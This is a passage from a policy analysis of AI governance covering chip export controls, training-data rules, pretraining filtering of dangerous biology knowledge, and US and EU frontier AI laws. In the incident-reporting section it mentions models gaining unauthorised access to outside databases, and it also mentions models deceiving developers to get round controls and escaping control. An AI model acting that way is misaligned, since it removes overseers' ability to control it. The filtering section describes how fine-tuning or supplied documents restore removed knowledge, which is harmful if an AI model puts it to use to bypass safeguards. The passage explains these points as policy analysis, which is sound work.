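No design for metering computation has a working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Existing chips will keep working without metering during those five and a half to eight years.

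### How well the export controls have worked

Chips are being smuggled into China, but the scale is uncertain. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he has acknowledged the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

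Much of the concern is about intermediaries. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and says that some of the chips may have ended up in China. At the hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott also mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

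Epoch AI's count gives some idea of how much smuggling could go unnoticed. About 3.4 million chips that are not in the total attributed to China belong to small known owners or unknown ones. Most of these are presumably in ordinary lawful use, but a few hundred thousand smuggled chips could easily be among them.

The count attributes 1.12 million chips to China, less than 6% of the world total. We would expect a small share if the controls had made chips scarce there, but it doesn't prove that they did. The smuggling and the renting abroad also suggest scarcity, because companies would hardly go to that trouble if they could buy equally good chips at home. This evidence doesn't show how much worse Chinese models are as a result, because a developer short of chips can rent them, use them more efficiently or concentrate on fewer projects.

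US policy has also become less strict about which chips China may buy. BIS considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, while Congress is trying to block the next generation, Blackwell. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If all of them arrived, they would add almost 80% to the number that Epoch AI attributes to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

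Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records list the licences as approved but the chips as not shipped. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were negligible as of July and that officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade.

Congress may soon take away some of BIS's discretion. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to put three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, into the annual defence bill, and Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three bills was law by 4 December.

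### Do controls speed up foreign substitutes?

The argument for the controls is mainly that governments can use them now but may not be able to later. While a few firms in allied countries make nearly all the best chips, those countries' governments can limit who trains frontier models without inspecting any model. Barnett adds that this opportunity may not return, because once large numbers of chips have spread to untracked owners, recovering them may be practically impossible.

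The argument against these controls is that cutting off imports gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Their customers have to buy from them even while their chips are worse, and the revenue pays for developing better ones. If China builds its own complete supply chain, the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to cut off China's supply. Any future treaty that relied on tracking chips would also have to cover Chinese factories. Imports from Mexico weakened American controls on methamphetamine precursors in much the same way, although a chip industry takes far longer to build than a drug laboratory.

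This argument is strong against controls on chips alone, but weaker when controls also cover chipmaking machines, because a Chinese chipmaker would need those machines to catch up. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

The disagreement depends on what China would do if it could buy freely. If Chinese companies would keep buying from Nvidia, the controls are helping to create a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips. If the Chinese government wants a domestic industry regardless, American sales would meanwhile give Chinese developers more computing power. The H200 episode slightly favours the second view, because Beijing was scrutinising the imports even after Washington had approved them. But it can't settle the matter, because four years of American controls may be what convinced Beijing not to rely on American chips.

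### Falling compute requirements

Even a complete record of every chip would become less useful as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slowest rate, training an equally capable model in three years would take about 370 of the same chips running for the same length of time. At the fastest rate, it would take about 170 chips after one year and about 3 after two years.

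That range is wide enough to make planning hard. Even at the slow end, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, which is a problem for hardware checks that need at least that long to arrive.

Small clusters are also much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a control system to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many chips a violator needs. This is a good reason to begin tracking before anyone is sure it will be necessary.

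Developers may also be able to spread a single training run over many small sites, each of which looks unremarkable.

Frontier developers tend to spend any gain in efficiency on a more capable model, so they still need huge data centres, and chip controls can keep reaching them. But as efficiency improves, the controls become less able to restrict models at any given level of danger. If a model that could help with a biological weapon needs a giant cluster this year, only a few companies can build it, but a few years later a university or a criminal group might manage it.

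### What a chip regulator could notice

A chip regulator could not detect a biased hiring tool, because the tool uses the same chips in the same way whether or not it treats women fairly. A sexual deepfake takes so little computing power that its maker may never need a data centre. A conversation with a suicidal user is one of millions that a chatbot company handles on the same machines. Stricter export licences or better customer checks would not help in any of these cases, because they would not give a regulator the information it needs.

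Controls on chips and cloud computing can partly address the cyberattack and the biological weapon. They can delay a hostile group or government that wants to train its own frontier model, and a report of a large training run can give officials time to ask for tests. But most attackers will use a model that someone else has trained. The Firefox attacks described earlier cost about $1,000 each, which would not stand out to a cloud company. Anyone with a downloaded model and a few chips can avoid cloud companies altogether, and foreign open-weight models make this even easier.

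Training reports are probably the most useful control for the risk of an AI agent acting outside its bounds. While a company uses a model only internally, customers and product regulators may not know it exists, but the chips and electricity are visible from the start. A government can use them to identify which company to visit, though not to detect whether an agent has begun to misbehave.

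## Rules on training data

Training data is more closely linked than chips to what a finished model can do. A regulator can count chips but can't see what a model learns on them. If a developer leaves a dangerous subject out of the training data, the model may never learn it, and a model can't reproduce private or illegal material that wasn't in its data. Better data can also correct some of a model's biases.

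Some developers already clean their data for these reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a language model's developer removed duplicate passages so the model would be less likely to memorise them, and used software to remove sensitive personal details and sexual content.

### Personal data and copyright

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to much AI training because text from the web contains a lot of personal data. A developer needs a legal basis for using this data, and people can object or ask for deletion. A developer can easily delete a record from a dataset, but a model already trained on it may still be able to reproduce it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took the view that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it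 is insignificant. If a developer had no right to use the data, a regulator may order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

Copyright law also governs whether developers may use the material. EU law lets them copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. In the United States, the main question is whether copying for training is fair use, which judges decide case by case.

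Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. If a model does contain copies, a copyright owner can take legal action over the model as well as over the original copying.

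Neither body of law does much about the six cases. A developer may have the legal right to train a model on a textbook that would help a poisoner. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake usually gives the model a photograph of the victim, so removing her pictures from the training data would not protect her.

### Data quality and bias

The AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, so their providers will have to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and examine it for likely biases. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed them to December 2027 for hiring tools (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

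The amendments also make bias easier to measure. A provider can't check whether a tool ranks Black applicants lower without knowing which applicants are Black, but the GDPR tightly restricts the use of data on race or health. According to the law firm COBALT, a new article in the AI Act allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, even if they don't provide high-risk systems.

Leaving race or sex out of the training data doesn't prevent bias in a hiring tool, because a CV contains other clues to them, such as a women's college or a career break. Balanced data helps more, but the outcome also depends on how the employer uses the scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and men average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. An employer who interviews the top half would see 54% of the men and 46% of the women,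 so a woman's chance of an interview would be about 15% lower than a man's. If the employer interviewed only the top 5%, it would see about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, and a woman's chance would be a third lower. Because the tool and its training data are the same in both cases, an inspector who looked only at the dataset could not tell the two employers apart.

### Published summaries

People can't object to the use of their data if they don't know about it. The AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to publish what the European Commission calls a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a standard template. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A company that adapts someone else's model has to describe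 only the data it added.

Compliance has been poor. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and believed 20 more were missing. The group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the 39 an average grade of C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The group has since examined 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* still describes the information in them as vague and incomplete. It also cites a report that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

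Even a good summary of training data would only help people decide where to investigate. A photographer might learn that a developer had copied a particular website, but a list of large sources would not reveal a few hundred illegal images among billions.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

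Thiel's team checked a dataset for known abuse images without looking at the images. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images. Software can compute the same kind of code for each image in a dataset and look for matches. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that developers make this check whenever they collect new images.

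LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, had filtered it before publishing it, but some illegal material got through. It withdrew the dataset and compared it with about 16 million hashes. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably already dead. It concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough and that anyone assembling images from the web should also use hash lists.

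Child sexual abuse images are close to the best case for a data check. Possessing them is illegal whatever the purpose, so nobody has to guess what the developer intends. Experts have already identified many of these images, so whoever compiles a dataset can check it against a list of their hashes before any model trains on it. The list can't detect images that nobody has reported.

Even here, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models and removed 1,098,047 that its software had flagged. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them (0.4%) as abuse material. Losing a million harmless items hardly matters to a developer with billions, but Amazon had also reported all the flagged items to NCMEC, the US centre that receives such reports, which found no actionable information in them. Amazon retracted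 the false reports and says it has since improved its detection.

Copies of the original LAION-5B remain in use. LAION can't recall them, but holders can compare their copy with the new version and delete the links that the new version leaves out. There are tens of millions of these links, and most are harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones led to abuse images.

Removing illegal images from training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't create new ones, because the model may combine things it has learned from lawful pictures. Cretu et al. (2025) tested a more drastic measure, removing all pictures of children, but current detection tools missed some. The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material, and they could get the filtered model to produce that image with only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed.

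### Orders to delete models

A regulator that discovers unlawful data after training can still act against the model. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

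The FTC then applied the remedy to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. It alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and, within 90 days, the models it had built with them. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner who called this "an important course correction", because the FTC had previously let offenders keep technology that got much of its value from such data. By 2023 the FTC had used deletion in five cases, by CyberScoop's count, including one against a diet app for children.

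If a company that broke the rules had to give back only the data, it could still profit from the model it trained on that data. Requiring it to delete the model matters more because the FTC often has no power to fine a company for this kind of deception.

Deletion may be far out of proportion to the offence. An order that covers every model built even "in part" from unlawful data could destroy a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because of a small fraction of its training set. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that deletion deters wrongdoing and can stop continuing harm, but considers this disproportion a serious flaw. This objection is much weaker for a face recognition model trained mainly on stolen photos than for a general-purpose model.

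The FTC may now be moving away from deletion orders. In March 2026 it settled a case against OkCupid, a dating site that had given nearly three million users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014, contrary to its privacy policy. The proposed order only bars OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting their data practices. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company confirmed in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. Law360 reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that people view deletion orders as "the more extreme measures".

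Clarifai deleted the photos twelve years after receiving them and did not say how long it had used the models. Deletion also doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people will have copies.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

For catastrophic risks, the most promising data rule would require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether this works by training several language models from scratch that differed only in their data.

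Their software first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged the roughly 8% that contained two or more. In the strict version, the researchers discarded all flagged documents. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones, which roughly halved the share removed in that phase. The milder version used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

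The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. To check for side effects, they tested the models on 53 subjects outside biology, on ordinary school and college biology, and on common sense and reading.

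The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their general scores did not noticeably fall, even though the strict filter had removed a lot of harmless science. Standard tests might, however, miss some of the damage.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly broke circuit-breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

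Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they lacked specific facts but could still read and reason. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against both fine-tuning and supplied information.

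This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, though a model can also explain the paper and answer questions about it. The weakness could be useful in a model that stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and then give trusted researchers access to a database that supplies it.

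### The cost of putting it back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, even though it resists 10,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and they expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

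Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and which biologists use for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain, but 99% of the gain on other proteins.

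Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable because most of it is public. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how much that skill adds to the danger of an attack.

Both studies found that filtering can remove specific knowledge without doing much damage elsewhere. Their apparent disagreement about how durable the effect is comes mostly from how easy the missing data is to get. Undoing the filtering costs less than a hundred dollars if the material is easy to download, but could cost much more if it is secret or needs expert work to assemble.

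Better filters may reduce the collateral damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. They found that developers could later restore the removed material without retraining from scratch, so a company could make a fuller version of the model for vetted users. They admit that filtering is a blunt tool for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but think it safer than relying on safeguards developers add after training.

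### What a filtered model can still do

A capable model may be able to work out what its developer left out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence of this when further training on permitted, non-viral data closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap with the original unfiltered model, depending on the test. But both they and Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt larger models more than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if size alone let a model fill the gaps.

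But these models are all tiny by late-2026 standards. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and none can search the web or reason at length. Frontier models can do both, so these experiments probably overstate how well filtering would keep information from a frontier model.

Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. They suspect that filtering works better on precise facts because these appear in only a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

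This makes data rules a poor fit for several of the six cases. A chatbot that had never read about suicide might be worse at noticing that a user was in danger. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions uses ordinary skills, such as running commands and managing files, which its developer can't remove without making it useless. Cyberattacks are similar, because finding a flaw in software takes the same knowledge as fixing it. Filtering suits biological weapons best, since some of the relevant knowledge is specialised and most users would never miss it.

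### Tiered access to pathogen data

If filtering lasts because the data is hard to get, governments could make the most dangerous data harder to get. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data while keeping nearly all other biological data open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five tiers by how much the data could add to a model's dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each higher tier.

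Medical research already works this way. Britain's OpenSAFELY, for instance, lets approved researchers analyse patient records without downloading them. The proposal would apply similar controls mainly to new data on viruses, especially data on the effects of particular changes to a virus. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where anyone can download it anonymously. She added that some developers guess what to leave out because they have no expert guidance on which data are risky.

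Open science can also save lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique, examines how the tiers would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine designers began working from it within days. Restricting only data on the effects of mutations might have left the genome open, but researchers needed that data to track new variants. An emergency exemption would help only if officials could recognise an emergency before they had seen much of the data and grant the exemption within days.

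The controls would also conflict with research funders' usual policy. US guidance for federally funded research favours depositing data in open repositories, though the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the guidance allows for privacy and security concerns.

How much science would lose depends on how much data governments restrict. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says it is unclear whether controls could be limited to human pathogens or would have to cover much more. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for narrow controls. When they withheld data on some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families, and data on other viruses did little to compensate. But this also means restricting data on one family would do little to limit models' abilities with other families, and much of the data on those is already public. Governments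 can't recall public data, so the proposal concentrates on data that laboratories have yet to produce.

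## Which AI models and developers the law covers

Controls on chips and data apply before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Laws on the model itself place duties on its developer, who can test it and knows it better than any official. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. All four use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention. Compute is easy to estimate, but it has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

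| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Largest fine | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model and its data; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
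| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Report on each new model and on incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
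| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

None of the four makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model.

### Two levels of duty in the EU

The AI Act's basic duties apply to any general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce text, or images or video from text. Its developer must publish the training summary and copyright policy described earlier, and write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model.

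The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* also lists cybersecurity and reporting requirements for these models.

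The 10^25 line is only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite the compute. The Commission can also impose the extra duties on a model below the line, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

### The American template

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

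A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it ensures its staff follow the rules. It must then follow the framework, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and report to the state on risks from internal use. SB 53's fines apply only to these large developers, so a start-up above the compute threshold has duties but faces no fine under the law for ignoring them.

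New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed it in December 2025 only after she and the legislature agreed on amendments. The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the fines. The state's financial regulator will write detailed rules and enforce them.

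The Illinois General Assembly added the audit in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor can see what the developer has redacted from its public documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. New York had planned a similar audit but dropped it during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

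Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers offer their models in all three states. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that Congress should pass a single law to override state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing.

The fines differ far more than the duties do. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

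### Which harms count

The three state laws deal only with catastrophic risk, and they define it almost identically. A model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
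- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

These laws therefore don't cover biased hiring tools or sexual deepfakes. They also don't cover a chatbot that responds badly to suicidal users, even hundreds of them, because each conversation is a separate incident. The legislators had biological weapons and uncontrolled agents in mind.

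The definition covers the cyberattack if a model breaks into a power grid largely on its own, but not if a criminal directs the same model step by step, however much damage follows. This distinction is odd, because a developer could use much the same safeguards in both cases.

The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. In California and Illinois, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer, the developer might not have to report such a break-in. The study says California will need to ensure that the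 government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths and covers harm to fundamental rights. A chatbot with tens of millions of users could arguably pose such a risk through many small harms.

### Whose safety standard?

California, New York and Illinois make large developers write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. If a developer's rules treat a model as too dangerous only when it could guide a complete novice through every step of making a pathogen, the developer could release a model that greatly helps trained biologists make one. It would still have complied with its rules, as long as it had described its approach honestly and followed it.

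The Illinois audit doesn't change this. Auditors will check whether a company has met its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation alleges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

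The group also claims that no law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This fairly describes the state laws but is too strong for the EU. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the developer has promised, and the Commission can decide that a developer has done too little. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail but leaves each developer to define its own risk levels and decide which to accept.

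SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have gone further than SB 53 by imposing a duty of reasonable care on developers. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's carelessness caused a catastrophe, and a court could have found a developer careless even if the developer had fully followed its own plan.

The case for the weaker approach is that nobody yet knows what a good standard would be. According to *Trust but Verify*, legislating too early may entrench bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later laws. John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

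This is a good argument for a first law, but a weaker one for fining developers only when they break their own promises, because vague promises are then the safest to make. A detailed framework gives the public more information, but also gives the attorney general more to enforce. Politics may explain the design as well as any theory does. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

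### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

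DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula uses the smaller number, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Using the total would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that the EU's extra duties apply.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two on standard tests:

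| | Llama 3.1 405B (2024 model) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024 model) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes | No |
| Above the state threshold? | No | No |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5% | 42.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama on general knowledge and was much better at mathematics and programming, with less than a tenth of the compute. Only Llama exceeds the EU's compute threshold, although it is the less capable model. Both are far behind the frontier of late 2026, but they show that compute and ability can be only loosely related, even among models from the same year.

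The formula covers only the main phase of training, and the rest is harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute another model used to write training examples, or compute wasted on a failed run. A model that keeps learning while people use it may have no clear end to its training. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but it doesn't mention generated data or failed runs. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, even if their laws had identical wording.

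### Why compute predicts less than it did

SB 1047's critics worried that as computing became cheaper, ordinary models would soon pass its threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill's sponsors added a condition that training must also have cost at least $100 million. But the threshold could also miss capable models. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

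One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers used to spend about 99% of training compute teaching the model to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that by 2025, 10% to 20% went to later stages such as reinforcement learning. State laws count this compute, but they can't account for how much more ability each operation may add than one used for text prediction.

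Longer reasoning when the model is in use has a similar effect. A model can write out more steps, or make many attempts and choose the best, without adding to its training compute. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but might take only 10^24 in one that does more work for each answer.

Small models can also learn from the output of large ones, which developers call distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by a much larger model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The small model then solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading general models of 2024, solved 9.3%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.7 × 10^20 operations,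 roughly 1/600,000 of California's threshold. Adding the small model's original training would still leave the total far below either threshold.

The gap grows each year as training becomes more efficient. Even at threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that needed slightly more than 10^26 operations to train would need less than 10^25 a little over two years later. Legislators can keep the threshold fixed and let equally capable models fall below it, or lower it and also cover many harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same dilemma.

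California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute meets both criteria well, which is the main reason to keep it as the measure despite its faults. The largest developers are also likely to train at least one model above any current threshold, so the law will probably still cover them.

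SB 53 requires a framework only for models above the threshold, and encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. A company could therefore have to assess its flagship model but not a distilled version with many of the same abilities. The law's whistleblower protection is wider and covers employees who report catastrophic risks from any of the company's general-purpose models.

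### Duties on running a model

*Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 paper, examines how the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI treat inference, the running of a finished model. Ansari found that all three use training compute as the trigger and none attaches a duty to inference. He didn't include the American state laws, but their thresholds also count only training compute.

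Developers still have duties after release. The EU requires them to keep reporting serious incidents, and California requires them to deal with risks from internal use. But no duty depends on how much compute someone uses to run a model.

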